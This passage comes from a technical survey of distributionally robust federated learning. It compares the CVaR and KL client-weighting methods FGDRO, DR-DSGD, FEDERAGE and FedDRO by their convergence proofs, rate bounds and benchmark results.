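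A client cannot compute its CVaR weight from its own loss alone. Once it knows s, it can find the weight by comparing s with its own loss, and it needs to know nothing else about the other clients.

DRFA has no such mechanism, because its weights stay fixed during the local steps. If C had all the weight in the example, it would take three full steps and the model would end at −0.59. B's loss there is 2.51, far above the 1.44 at the start of the round. Under FGDRO-CVaR, C stops once its estimate falls below the threshold, which would happen after two steps even with s held at 1.05.

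The local copies of s are only useful for a while, though. A client's threshold rises when the client is active and falls when it is not, so without contact with the server it moves towards the client's own loss. From then on, each client is active in a share K/N of its steps however high its loss is, so all clients have the same influence. This has already started in the table, where B becomes active although C is the worst client. The thresholds must therefore move very little between rounds.

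### The theorem and where its counts come from

Guo and Yang assume that the loss on every example is L-smooth with slope at most C, and that sampled losses and gradients have variance at most σ². Theorem 4.3 sets η of order R^(−3/2), β of order 1/R and I of order R, where R is the number of rounds. The output (w̃, s̃) then has a nearby point (w′, s′) for which the squared distance and the squared subgradient norm of F are both of order R^(−1/2). Setting this equal to ε² gives

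- R = O(ε⁻⁴) communication rounds,
- I = O(ε⁻⁴) local steps in each, and
- RI = O(ε⁻⁸) samples per client.

The output is the average of the clients' models at a random step of a random round.

F is weakly convex in w and s jointly, so it has a smooth Moreau envelope. The proof tracks how much each local step lowers this envelope at the averaged model and threshold.

Two kinds of error get in the way. The first is client drift. Each local step moves a model by at most ηC, so after I steps a client's model can be up to 2ηIC from the average. The second is the tracking error, the gap between u_i and client i's loss on the averaged model. Its mean square is of order

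1/(βRI) + β + η²I² + η²/β²

where the terms come from the initial error, sampling noise, client drift and lag. As in the proof for SONX, the kink makes this error count at its full size and not squared, so it must be of order ε². That fixes the parameters one after another:

| Source | Contribution to the squared envelope gradient | Setting that makes it ε² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in u_i | √β | β = ε⁴ |
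| Lag in u_i | η/β | η = ε⁶ |
| Client drift | ηI | I = ε⁻⁴ |
| Initial height of the envelope | 1/(ηRI) | RI = ε⁻⁸ |

Drift limits the movement in one round to about ηI = ε². While the envelope gradient is larger than ε, each step lowers the envelope by about ηε², so a round of I steps lowers it by about ηIε² = ε⁴, and ε⁻⁴ rounds are enough. With I = 1, the bound would be ε⁻⁸ rounds for the same number of samples. Local steps therefore reduce the proven number of rounds here, but not for DRFA.

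Running SONX across clients, with communication at every step, would take ε⁻⁶ rounds and ε⁻⁶ samples per client. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million of each, compared with 10,000 rounds and 100 million samples for FGDRO-CVaR. SONX needs fewer samples because it adds a correction to the moving average.

The proof has a gap where it replaces the sampled gradient with its mean. The batch that supplies the gradient has already been used to update u_i, so it also affects whether the client is active. A client close to the threshold is more likely to be active when its batch is hard, which biases the gradients it contributes. SONX avoids this by comparing s with the estimate from before the new batch arrived, and the same small change would close the gap here.

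The theorem's settings are also far from practical ones. At ε = 0.1 they are η = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 local steps per round. Guo and Yang start s at zero, and with this η, s would take about 100 rounds to reach a loss of 1. While s is below every client's loss, all clients are active and the method is ordinary training with equal client weights. Most of Guo and Yang's experiments used 32 local steps per round and 20,000 in total, or 625 rounds.

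### The factor K/N weakens the guarantee

The factor K/N in the objective F also shrinks its subgradients. If F has a subgradient of norm ε at some point, the corresponding subgradient of the CVaR objective has norm εN/K.

With 100 clients, K = 1 and slopes of at most 1, this can make the guarantee empty. For any model, if s lies between the highest and second-highest client losses, only one client is active. The derivative of F with respect to s is then zero, and the gradient with respect to w is that client's gradient divided by 100, so its norm is at most 0.01. Every model, including an untrained one, is therefore 0.01-stationary for F with a suitable threshold.

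Bringing the CVaR subgradient itself down to ε requires replacing ε by εK/N in the theorem, which gives (N/K)⁴ε⁻⁴ rounds and (N/K)⁸ε⁻⁸ samples per client. For the worst tenth of clients, that is 10,000 times as many rounds and 100 million times as many samples. These factors depend only on the fraction K/N, so they stay constant if K grows in proportion to N. They come from an upper bound, and the real slowdown may be much smaller. Dropping K/N from the objective would not avoid them, because the hinge would then have slope N/K and amplify every error in u_i.

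### Compared with AFL-BR at K = 1

At K = 1 both algorithms minimise the worst-client loss. In their published forms, FGDRO-CVaR needs ε⁻⁴ rounds and AFL-BR needs (log N)²ε⁻⁸, and both use on the order of ε⁻⁸ samples per client for a fixed N. But AFL-BR's ε refers to the worst-client loss itself, while FGDRO-CVaR's refers to that loss divided by N. With ε = 0.1 for the worst-client loss in both cases, and ignoring other constants, the bounds are:

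| Clients | FGDRO-CVaR, rounds | FGDRO-CVaR, samples per client | AFL-BR, rounds and samples per client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10³² | 5 × 10⁹ |

FGDRO-CVaR has a smaller bound on rounds than AFL-BR only when ε is below about √(log N)/N, which is 0.15 for ten clients and 0.02 for 100. AFL-BR has the smaller bound on samples in every row.

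FGDRO-CVaR has no vector with one entry per client, so it avoids the hidden dependence on N that Bai and colleagues found in DRFA and gradient descent ascent. It depends on N only through the scaling of F. Bai and colleagues did not include FGDRO-CVaR in their table of rates or their experiments.

For FGDRO-CVaR, Guo and Yang assume that the loss on every example is smooth and has a bounded slope, whereas AFL-BR requires this only of each client's expected loss. But FGDRO-CVaR requires only that the noise in sampled losses has finite variance, which is weaker than AFL-BR's condition on the noise's tails.

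The two theorems also measure stationarity differently: Guo and Yang's measure covers both w and s, while AFL-BR's covers only w. This difference has a limited effect when K is a whole number and ε is below 1/N. A small derivative with respect to s then means that the client weights sum to almost the right total, and correcting the total by adjusting the weights of clients tied at the threshold changes the gradient of F by at most Cε.

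### Full participation, privacy and Adam

Every client takes part in every round of FGDRO-CVaR, as in AFL-BR. That is realistic for a group of hospitals but not for phones. If some clients missed a round, their loss estimates would go out of date as the model changed, and the theorem does not cover that case.

A client's returned threshold also reveals how many of its steps were active to anyone who knows η, I and K/N. In the example, B and C both return 1.05, the value they started with, so each had exactly one active step out of three. Guo and Yang suggest homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up numbers without reading them. But encryption would also hide false values. A malicious client could return a threshold so high that the average exceeds every honest client's loss, and all the honest clients would then stop training.

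Guo and Yang give no Adam version of FGDRO-CVaR because the kink in the CVaR objective makes averages of past gradients unreliable. SONEX avoids this problem on a single machine, but Guo and Yang leave finding a provably convergent adaptive method for the federated CVaR problem as an open question.

### FEDERAGE and unknown participation

Rahimi and Kalogerias start from the opposite situation, in which an unknown process decides which clients respond in each round and the server averages whatever arrives. Client i's effective weight p_i is its weight in the server's average, averaged over all rounds. Suppose two clients always respond and a third responds in one round out of ten. The third has a weight of 1/3 in those rounds and zero in the rest, so p_3 is about 0.03. They prove that for convex losses, FedAvg with plain averaging minimises Σ p_i ℓ_i(w), with an error of order 1/√T after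 T rounds.

Their algorithm, FEDERAGE, protects against a bad set of weights p without estimating them. Let X be the loss on a random batch, drawn by picking client i with probability p_i and then a batch from its data. The objective is

(1 − γ) × mean of X + γ × CVaR of X over its worst fraction τ

Each client again stores a local threshold and multiplies a batch's gradient by 1 − γ + γ/τ if the batch loss reaches the threshold, and by 1 − γ otherwise. The larger factor, κ, is the most the method can magnify a single batch's gradient. Rahimi and Kalogerias recommend γ between 0.1 and 0.5 and τ between 0.01 and 0.1, so κ ranges from 1.9 to 50.5. The third client's share of the total weight can rise from 0.03 to at most 0.06 at the mildest of these settings, and to about 0.52 at the most aggressive. A client that never responds has p_i = 0, so its weight stays zero whatever the value of κ.

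The objective applies CVaR directly to batch losses, so one batch gives an unbiased gradient and the method needs no moving averages. But the objective is no longer group DRO, because it weights batches rather than clients. Suppose two clients respond equally often, every batch from client 1 has a loss of 0.5, and each batch from client 2 has a loss of 0 or 0.9 with equal probability. Client 1 has the higher average loss, 0.5 against 0.45, so CVaR over clients with K = 1 gives it all the weight. CVaR over the worst quarter of batches gives all the weight to client 2's batches with a loss of 0.9.

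The batch size determines how much the two objectives differ. With one example per batch, FEDERAGE is example-level DRO. If all clients had equally large datasets and each batch were a whole dataset, it would be CVaR over clients, weighted by participation. Rahimi and Kalogerias warn that very large batches leave less freedom to reweight individual examples. This is an advantage when the aim is to protect whole groups.

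The factor κ appears in the κ/√T error bound for convex losses because magnifying gradients by up to κ also magnifies their noise, so the proof uses a smaller step size, proportional to 1/κ. Extra local steps do not improve the order of this bound, because client drift offsets any gain from them. The theorem applies to the average of the models from all rounds, which is another reason it does not carry over to neural networks. Rahimi and Kalogerias leave nonconvex losses to future work.

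They tested FEDERAGE with 30 clients, each holding images from at most two classes, of which three responded in each round. In the skewed setting, the three clients with the rarest classes seldom responded. SCAFFOLD, one of the baselines, corrects client drift but has to send a second vector as large as the model, whereas FEDERAGE sends one extra number. Test accuracies after 10,000 rounds, in per cent, were:

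| Dataset | Participation | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FEDERAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | Equal | 79.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| MNIST digits | Skewed | 78.2 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Equal | 75.1 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Skewed | 61.8 | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal | 51.4 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | 50.6 | 50.6 | 56.3 |

The clearest evidence that FEDERAGE helps with uneven participation comes from Fashion-MNIST, where SCAFFOLD lost seven points when participation was skewed and FEDERAGE lost none. On CIFAR-10 the gain is about six points in both settings, so it must come mainly from the differences between the clients' data. None of the baselines was a group DRO method, so the experiments don't show whether CVaR over batches protects rare clients better than CVaR over clients would.

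## Weighting every client by its loss with DR-DSGD and FGDRO-KL

In federated learning, it helps to write the gradient of the KL objective, F = λ log( (1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ) ), as

∇F = (1/N) Σ (g_i/g) ∇ℓ_i, where g_i = exp(ℓ_i/λ) and g = (1/N) Σ g_i

Client i can compute g_i from its own loss, but the average g depends on all the clients. To compute its multiplier g_i/g, the client needs only g as a shared number, just as it needs only the threshold s in FGDRO-CVaR. In the example with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 and λ = 0.5, g is 7.22, so the multiplier is 0.21 for the lowest loss and 3.40 for the highest.

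### DR-DSGD drops the logarithm

Ben Issaid, Elgabli and Bennis (2022), in *DR-DSGD*, avoid the shared number by minimising the average of the exponentials itself:

H = (1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ)

The logarithm is increasing, so H and F have the same minimisers. They also have the same stationary points, because ∇H = (H/λ)∇F. In ∇H, client i's gradient has weight exp(ℓ_i/λ)/λ, which the client can compute alone.

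This suits a network without a server, in which each device exchanges models only with a few neighbours. In every round, each device does the following:

1. Draw a batch and compute its mean loss and its gradient.
2. Move the model against the gradient by a step of size η × exp(mean loss/λ)/λ.
3. Send the model to the neighbours, and replace it with a weighted average of its own model and theirs.

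Suppose three devices A, B and C form a line. The averaging rule in the experiments of Ben Issaid and colleagues gives each link a weight of 1/3, so A keeps two thirds of its own model and adds one third of B's. A change at C takes two rounds to reach A. The convergence bound contains a number ρ below one that is larger when the models take longer to agree. It is 4/9 for this line and would be zero if a server averaged all the models.

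A drawback of dropping the logarithm is that the size of ∇H relative to ∇F changes during training. If all the losses start at 5 and λ is 0.5, H starts at about 22,000 and approaches 1 as the losses approach zero. A step size that is safe at the start is then far too small at the end.

The mean loss of a batch, put inside the exponential, also gives a biased estimate. The theorem controls this bias with large batches. After T rounds with batches of B examples, the average squared norm of ∇H is at most of order

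1/(ηT) + 1/B + ρη²

Bringing this down to ε² requires B to be of order ε⁻². Guo and Yang list the cost of DR-DSGD as ε⁻³ rounds and ε⁻⁶ samples per client. Those figures do not fit together, since ε⁻³ rounds with batches of ε⁻² use ε⁻⁵ samples. The bound itself gives different counts for different step sizes:

| DR-DSGD with batches of order ε⁻² | Rounds | Samples per client |
| --- | --- | --- |
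| Published step size, of order 1/√T | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Step size of order ε | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁵ |
| A server averages after every step (ρ = 0), constant step size | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |

A constant step size works in the last case because large batches reduce the noise in the gradient as well as the bias. The number of clients and λ are fixed in all three rows. Ben Issaid and colleagues state their convergence rate only for λ ≥ 1, and the constants on the second and third terms of the bound grow without limit as λ approaches zero.

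The experiments compare DR-DSGD with the same method without exponential weights. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were split between ten devices so that most held only some of the classes, and λ was set to 6. DR-DSGD's accuracy on the worst device was about 7 points higher on Fashion-MNIST and 10 points higher on CIFAR-10, with almost the same average accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 70% on the worst device in a tenth of the rounds that the unweighted method needed.

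It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. At λ = 6, a device at chance level on ten classes (a loss of 2.3) counts only 1.47 times as much as a device with zero loss. For losses in this range, the factor exp(ℓ_i/λ)/λ also shrinks the step to between a sixth and a quarter of η, and both methods used the same η by default. Smaller steps may therefore explain part of the gain.

The effect of λ is easier to interpret. With 25 devices and 300 rounds, the test accuracies, in per cent, were:

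| Dataset | λ | Average | Worst tenth of devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 71.5 | 49.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 72.3 | 48.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 73.4 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.8 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 61.0 | 44.9 |

Lowering λ from 5 to 2 gained 5 to 6 points on the worst devices and cost 2 to 4 points on average.

### FGDRO-KL, line by line

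FGDRO-KL keeps the logarithm and estimates the shared number g. It also replaces large batches with moving averages. Client i stores a model w_i, an estimate u_i of its own loss, an estimate v_i of g, and a running average m_i of its weighted gradients. At the start of a round it replaces w_i, v_i and m_i with the server's averages but keeps u_i. It then takes I local steps:

1. Draw a small batch z and set u_i ← (1 − β₁)u_i + β₁ℓ(w_i; z).
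2. Set v_i ← (1 − β₂)v_i + β₂ exp(u_i/λ).
3. Compute the weighted gradient h_i = (exp(u_i/λ)/v_i) ∇ℓ(w_i; z).
4. Set m_i ← (1 − β₃)m_i + β₃h_i.
5. Move the model, w_i ← w_i − ηm_i.

The client then sends w_i, m_i and v_i to the server. These are two vectors the size of the model and one number, so each round takes about twice as much communication as FedAvg.

Step 3 of the algorithm printed in Guo and Yang's paper has exp(u_i) in the numerator. It should be exp(u_i/λ), as in the gradient formula and the paper's proofs. Code that followed the printed line would weight the clients as if λ were 1, whatever value the user chose. In the example with λ = 0.5, the worst client would get 0.43 of the total weight instead of 0.68, and the steps would be about a third of the correct length.

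Step 2 has a side effect. Between rounds, each client updates v_i using only its own loss, so v_i moves towards exp(u_i/λ) and the multiplier moves towards one. A client with a multiplier of one counts exactly as much as it would under equal weighting. The table follows the multipliers of the clients with the highest and lowest losses in the example, with their loss estimates held fixed:

| Local steps since the last round | Loss 1.6, β₂ = 0.01 | Loss 0.2, β₂ = 0.01 | Loss 1.6, β₂ = 0.1 | Loss 0.2, β₂ = 0.1 |
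| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.40 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 2.05 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.88 |

Guo and Yang tuned the β parameters over 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With their usual 32 local steps, λ = 0.5 and β set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, the clients would have nearly equal weights by the end of each round. But the server's average of the v_i stays correct, so the weights recover at the start of the next round.

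Khanduri, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *FedDRO* that this kind of drift can prevent convergence. They study a version of FedAvg in which every client replaces the shared average with its own current value at each local step (β₂ = 1). For the KL objective, all the multipliers would then be one after the first local step. Khanduri and colleagues construct smooth functions for which this method does not converge to a stationary point, however small the step size. This holds even without sampling noise, and even if the server averages the clients' values once per round.

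Their own algorithm, FedDRO, shares these values after every local step and the models only occasionally. Reaching a gradient norm of ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ exchanges of models and ε⁻⁴/N exchanges of single numbers per client, after converting their result from the squared norm. The single-number messages are tiny, but where the delay per message is the bottleneck, exchanging one at every step loses most of the benefit of local steps. FedDRO's KL objective also weights individual examples pooled across clients, so it does not protect clients as groups.

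### Where ε⁻³ rounds and ε⁻⁴ samples come from

FGDRO-KL shares v_i only once per round, so its proof needs β₂ to be small enough that v_i hardly drifts. Guo and Yang assume that every sampled loss lies between 0 and a constant C, is smooth and has bounded slope, and that sampled losses and gradients have bounded variance. With all the β parameters of the same order β, they bound the average squared norm of ∇F by four terms:

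| Source | Contribution | Setting that makes it ε² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the moving averages | β | β = ε² |
| Drift between rounds | β²I² | I = 1/ε |
| Length of the model's steps | η | η = ε² |
| Initial height of the objective | 1/(ηRI) | RI = ε⁻⁴ |

Theorem 5.3 sets I = R^(1/3), where R is the number of rounds, and gives a squared gradient norm of order R^(−2/3). A gradient norm of order ε therefore requires R = ε⁻⁴/I = ε⁻³ rounds. Each client uses one small batch per local step, for a total of ε⁻⁴ samples.

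At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, FGDRO-KL needs 1,000 rounds of 10 local steps, whereas FGDRO-CVaR needs 10,000 rounds of 10,000 local steps. The difference comes mainly from the loss estimates. The exponential is smooth, so an error e in the estimate u_i changes the gradient by order e, and the bound contains e². This allows β = ε², whereas the kink in the CVaR objective requires β = ε⁴.

FGDRO-KL's sample count matches the ε⁻⁴ baseline for ordinary nonconvex training, but it takes more rounds than DR-DSGD with a server and large batches. That version of DR-DSGD needs only ε⁻² rounds for the same order of samples. FGDRO-KL's advantage is that it works with batches of any size.

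The proof has a small gap where one step leaves a noise term that does not shrink with β and the next step omits it. This term can be avoided because a single batch changes u_i by at most βC and sampled gradients are bounded, so the batch's influence on its own weight is of order β.

### Adam in the local steps

FGDRO-KL-Adam adds a running average of squared gradients, q_i ← (1 − β₄)q_i + β₄h_i², with the square taken separately for each parameter. The model update becomes

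w_i ← w_i − η m_i/(√q_i + τ)

where τ is a small positive constant. Parameters with consistently small gradients therefore get larger steps. The server averages q_i too, so each client now sends three vectors and one number.

Guo and Yang prove the same rate for the Adam version as for FGDRO-KL. Because gradients are bounded, √q_i + τ lies between τ and G + τ for some constant G. Each step then lowers F by at least η‖∇F‖²/(2(G + τ)), minus an error of order (η/τ)‖∇F − m‖², where m is the average of the m_i. This error is small if m stays close to ∇F, which it does because F is smooth. A short step changes ∇F only slightly, so gradients from a few steps ago still approximate the current one. FGDRO-CVaR has no Adam version because its objective lacks this smoothness.

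The theorem does not show that Adam is faster, because dividing the error by the progress gives a factor of about 2G/τ, which is 200 million for G = 1 and the common setting τ = 10⁻⁸.

Adam can also undo the client weights. Multiplying all of a client's gradients by 3.40 multiplies both m_i and √q_i by 3.40, so the step stays the same when τ is negligible. The server's average of q_i prevents this at the start of a round, but q_i then moves towards the client's own squared gradients. With β₄ = 0.1, those squared gradients make up 97% of q_i after 32 local steps. The proof applies one common set of step sizes to the averaged m, which is accurate only if β₄I is small.

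### The rate depends on λ

KL's better rate holds for a fixed λ. Guaranteeing that the KL objective is within ε of the worst-client loss requires λ ≤ ε/log N, and the constants in the theorem grow as λ shrinks. The better rate therefore does not make KL a faster way to protect the worst client.

Guo and Yang's proof bounds the exponentials by exp(C/λ). For C = 5 and λ = 0.5 this is about 22,000, and the proof uses its square. Setting λ = ε/log N turns it into

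exp(C log N/ε) = N^(C/ε)

With 100 clients, C = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰. The bound then grows faster than any power of 1/ε. The number of rounds has an extra factor of N⁴ for FGDRO-CVaR at K = 1, and only (log N)² for AFL-BR. Both have far better proven bounds than FGDRO-KL for the worst-client loss itself.

Much of this growth comes from the method of proof. The true multiplier g_i/g is never more than N, because g includes the term g_i/N. The proof separately bounds the numerator from above by exp(C/λ) and the denominator v_i from below by 1, so it doesn't use the relationship between them.

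But v_i can cause trouble when λ is small, because it tracks a quantity that varies over many orders of magnitude. Suppose λ = 0.5 and all the losses fall quickly from 5 to 1. The exponentials then fall from 22,000 to 7.4. With β₂ = 0.01, it takes about 800 steps before what remains of the old value in v_i is as small as the new value. Until then the multipliers are far too small, which slows training.

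The problem mostly disappears for larger λ. At λ = C the constant is e ≈ 2.7, and the DR-DSGD experiments used λ between 2 and 9. FGDRO-KL's rate is therefore a good argument for mild reweighting of the clients, where λ is not small compared with the losses.

### Replacing the exponential

Earlier single-machine methods, in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* and in Qi and colleagues' work on KL constraints, apply the same exponential weights to single examples. This is easier in one respect, because the exponential of a random example's loss is an unbiased estimate of the average exponential, so only the logarithm causes bias. With groups, the exponential applies to an expected loss and causes bias too.

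For groups, dropping the logarithm leaves an average of smooth functions of the group losses, so the rates of SOX and of Jiang and colleagues apply for a fixed λ. FGDRO-KL uses on the order of Nε⁻⁴ samples in total across its N clients, which matches SOX.

Another option is to replace the logarithm with a trainable number. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a formula of this kind for weights on examples. For groups it reads

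F = min over s of [ s − λ + (λ/N) Σ exp((ℓ_i − s)/λ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = F, and client i's multiplier is then exp((ℓ_i − s)/λ). Here s has the same role as the threshold in FGDRO-CVaR. But the multiplier still depends exponentially on s, so a value of s that is too low by 5λ makes every multiplier about 150 times too large.

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, replace the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for large losses. With a constant c between 0 and 1, their objective for groups is

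min over s of [ s − λ + (λ/(cN)) Σ log(1 + c exp((ℓ_i − s)/λ)) ]

As c approaches zero, this becomes the previous formula. For positive c, every group's weight stays below 1/(cN). Choosing c = K/N therefore gives the same cap of 1/K as CVaR, but with weights that change smoothly. For the example with λ = 0.5 and K = 2, the weights are:

| Group loss | KL | Gladin and colleagues, c = 0.4 | CVaR, K = 2 |
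| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If corrupt labels raise the last loss to 3.0, its weight rises to 0.49, compared with 0.97 under KL.

The new objective is at most λcN below the KL objective when c is less than 1/N. A close approximation therefore needs a small c, which allows multipliers of up to 1/c. For convex losses, Gladin and colleagues prove that the error after T steps is of order 1/(c√T) plus a term proportional to c, with no factor of exp(C/λ). They have no corresponding rate for nonconvex losses.

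Their gradient estimates are unbiased only when the loss inside the function is exact, as for a single example. A group's loss is an expectation, so an algorithm would still need a moving average for each group. With those averages, the objective fits the form SOX handles, and the constants should grow as powers of 1/c and 1/λ instead of exponentially. That makes it a promising replacement for the exponential in FGDRO-KL, but Gladin and colleagues did not test it in federated learning.

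### Softmax weights computed by the server

In *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) compute the KL weights on the server. At the start of a round, each client estimates its loss on a large batch and sends the estimate to the server. The clients then take local steps, and the server combines their updates with weights p_i proportional to exp(estimated loss/λ). These weights always sum to one, so there is no v_i that can lag behind. The method also handles constraints on the clients by switching to the constraints' gradients when the model violates them.

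For convex losses, this removes the exponential constant even when λ is small. Let M(w) be the worst-client loss and w* its minimiser, and suppose that every loss estimate is within e of the truth. The weighted loss is then at most λ log N + 2e below M(w). At w* the weighted loss cannot exceed M(w*), so

M(w) − M(w*) ≤ Σ p_i [ℓ_i(w) − ℓ_i(w*)] + λ log N + 2e

By convexity, the sum is at most the quantity that gradient steps control in ordinary training. An error in estimating a client's loss therefore adds at most twice its size to the final error, however small λ is. Without constraints, λ = ε/(2 log N) is small enough. Luo and colleagues' method needs ε⁻² rounds and, up to logarithmic factors, batches of ε⁻² examples to estimate the losses, for a total of ε⁻⁴ samples per client. Clients can take up to order 1/ε local steps per round without worsening this rate.

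The argument does not carry over to neural networks because their losses are nonconvex. The weighted gradient can then point in the wrong direction even when the gap between the weighted loss and the worst-client loss is small. AFL-BR's proof avoids this problem by tracking how the gap changes with the model's parameters.

Luo and colleagues also allow only m of the N clients to take part in each round, whereas FGDRO-KL needs all of them. Partial participation adds an error of order σ/m when m is much smaller than N. Here σ measures how far the client losses spread below the maximum, and it must be large enough that, for every j, at least j + 1 clients have losses within jσ/N of that maximum. A single client with a high loss can make σ large. If one client out of 100 has a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 1, σ must be at least 200. With ten clients per round, the extra error is then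 about 19, many times larger than the losses. The guarantee is therefore useful when many clients have losses close to the highest, but not for protecting a single unusual hospital.

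## CVaR and KL compared on the same federated datasets

Guo and Yang tested FGDRO-CVaR, FGDRO-KL and FGDRO-KL-Adam on six datasets under nearly the same protocol. KL did better than CVaR on both text datasets, but the image results were mixed. The largest gains came with Adam, and the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the KL objective.

### Data, clients and training

Five of the datasets have natural groups, such as hospitals or sources of text:

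| Dataset | Task | Clients | Largest client ÷ smallest | Network | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile | Predict the next token of text | 17 text domains | 258 | GPT-2 | The same 17 domains |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | 4 groups, by toxicity and mention of Black identity | 36 | DistilBERT | 16 groups, by identity and toxicity |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue images | 3 hospitals | 1 | DenseNet-121 | 1 other hospital |
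| iWildCam2020 | Identify animals in photographs | 8, sharing 243 camera locations | 1.7 | ResNet50 | The same 243 locations |
| PovertyMap | Predict poverty from satellite images | 13 regions | 5.9 | ResNet50 | 5 other regions |

For the sixth dataset, CIFAR-10, they removed 80% of the images from five of the ten classes and split the rest among 100 clients. They drew the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how much the clients differ. With a parameter of 0.3, most clients hold mainly a few classes, and with 10 their mixes are similar.

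Every method used batches of 32 examples and 32 local steps per round. Training lasted 20,000 local steps, or 200,000 on Pile. Guo and Yang chose the initial step size from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged results over three random seeds. They do not give the values of K or λ in their description of the experiments. The omission matters most for Camelyon17, where K = 1 means training on one hospital at a time, K = 2 means training on two, and K = 3 is ordinary equal weighting.

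Besides FedAvg, SCAFFOLD, DRFA and DR-DSGD, the baselines include FedProx and FedAdam, which both minimise the average loss. FedProx penalises the distance between a client's model and the global one. FedAdam uses SGD on the clients and Adam on the server.

### The results

The Pile column shows log-perplexity (the average loss per token) on the worst domain, so lower is better. Higher is better in all the other columns. CivilComments and CIFAR-10 show worst-group accuracy in per cent, and Camelyon17 shows plain accuracy. iWildCam shows macro F1 × 100, which weights every species equally. PovertyMap shows the correlation between predicted and true values in the worst region.

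| Method | Pile | CivilComments | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | PovertyMap | CIFAR-10 (0.3) | CIFAR-10 (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 8.085 | 64.2 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 0.730 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 7.975 | 64.4 | 88.5 | 45.3 | 0.723 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| FedProx | 8.079 | 64.3 | 87.0 | 39.3 | 0.731 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| FedAdam | 7.242 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 35.7 | 0.729 | 48.6 | 44.6 |
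| DRFA | 8.014 | 63.3 | 83.0 | 42.0 | 0.707 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| DR-DSGD | 8.023 | 62.7 | 92.7 | 31.6 | 0.716 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| FGDRO-CVaR | 8.145 | 66.9 | 86.7 | 50.8 | 0.744 | 41.0 | 40.1 |
| FGDRO-KL | 7.932 | 69.2 | 92.4 | 52.0 | 0.725 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| FGDRO-KL-Adam | 3.608 | 66.3 | 94.0 | 44.9 | 0.783 | 52.8 | 51.1 |

FGDRO-KL beat FGDRO-CVaR on Pile, CivilComments, Camelyon17 and the CIFAR-10 split with more similar clients. FGDRO-CVaR was better on PovertyMap and on the CIFAR-10 split with very different clients. In a t-test on the reported means and spreads, each of these differences is significant at the 5% level, but the difference on iWildCam is not. The spreads reflect only variation between random seeds, so a different K or λ could still change which method does better.

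Guo and Yang's significance tests compare their methods only with the baselines. The published results also wrongly list FGDRO-CVaR and FGDRO-KL as significantly better than DR-DSGD on Camelyon17, where DR-DSGD has the higher average.

On the two text datasets, Pile and CivilComments, FGDRO-KL improved on FedAvg in both worst-case and average performance. On Pile, FGDRO-CVaR had higher worst and average log-perplexity than FedAvg (8.145 against 8.085, and 6.907 against 6.785). On CivilComments, it gained 2.8 points on the worst group but lost 0.6 on average. The paper's conclusion that its methods improve worst-case performance without hurting average performance is therefore not true of FGDRO-CVaR on text. On Camelyon17, FGDRO-CVaR was half a point below FedAvg, within the spread between seeds.

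Scores can also differ more between two methods with the same objective than between CVaR and KL. For a given λ, DR-DSGD and FGDRO-KL have the same minimisers, yet FGDRO-KL scored 6.5 points higher on CivilComments and 20 points higher on iWildCam. FGDRO-KL and FGDRO-CVaR differed by 2.3 and 1.2 points on the same datasets. The scores therefore depend heavily on the algorithms and their settings.

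DRFA did worse than FedAvg on four of the five natural datasets. Krouka and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained the last layer of a pretrained network on Fashion-MNIST. In three settings, DRFA's worst test accuracy was 32.5%, 37.3% and 30.6%, compared with 24.9%, 27.7% and 14.0% for FedAvg. SCAFFOLD beat DRFA in all three, even though SCAFFOLD minimises the average loss. Its correction for client drift may have helped the worst clients more than DRFA's reweighting did.

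### What each test measures

Only the Pile experiment directly measures the loss on the worst training group. Even there, Guo and Yang ran the FGDRO methods for only the first 20,000 of 200,000 training steps to find a weight for each domain, then kept those weights fixed for the rest. The Pile scores are therefore mainly a comparison of two sets of fixed weights.

On CivilComments, most test groups do not have their own client in training. For example, non-toxic comments that mention Muslims mostly belong to the large client of non-toxic comments that do not mention Black identity, and a low loss on that client does not guarantee a low loss on this subset. FGDRO-KL's 69.2% is still close to the 70.0% that group DRO reached on a single machine in WILDS.

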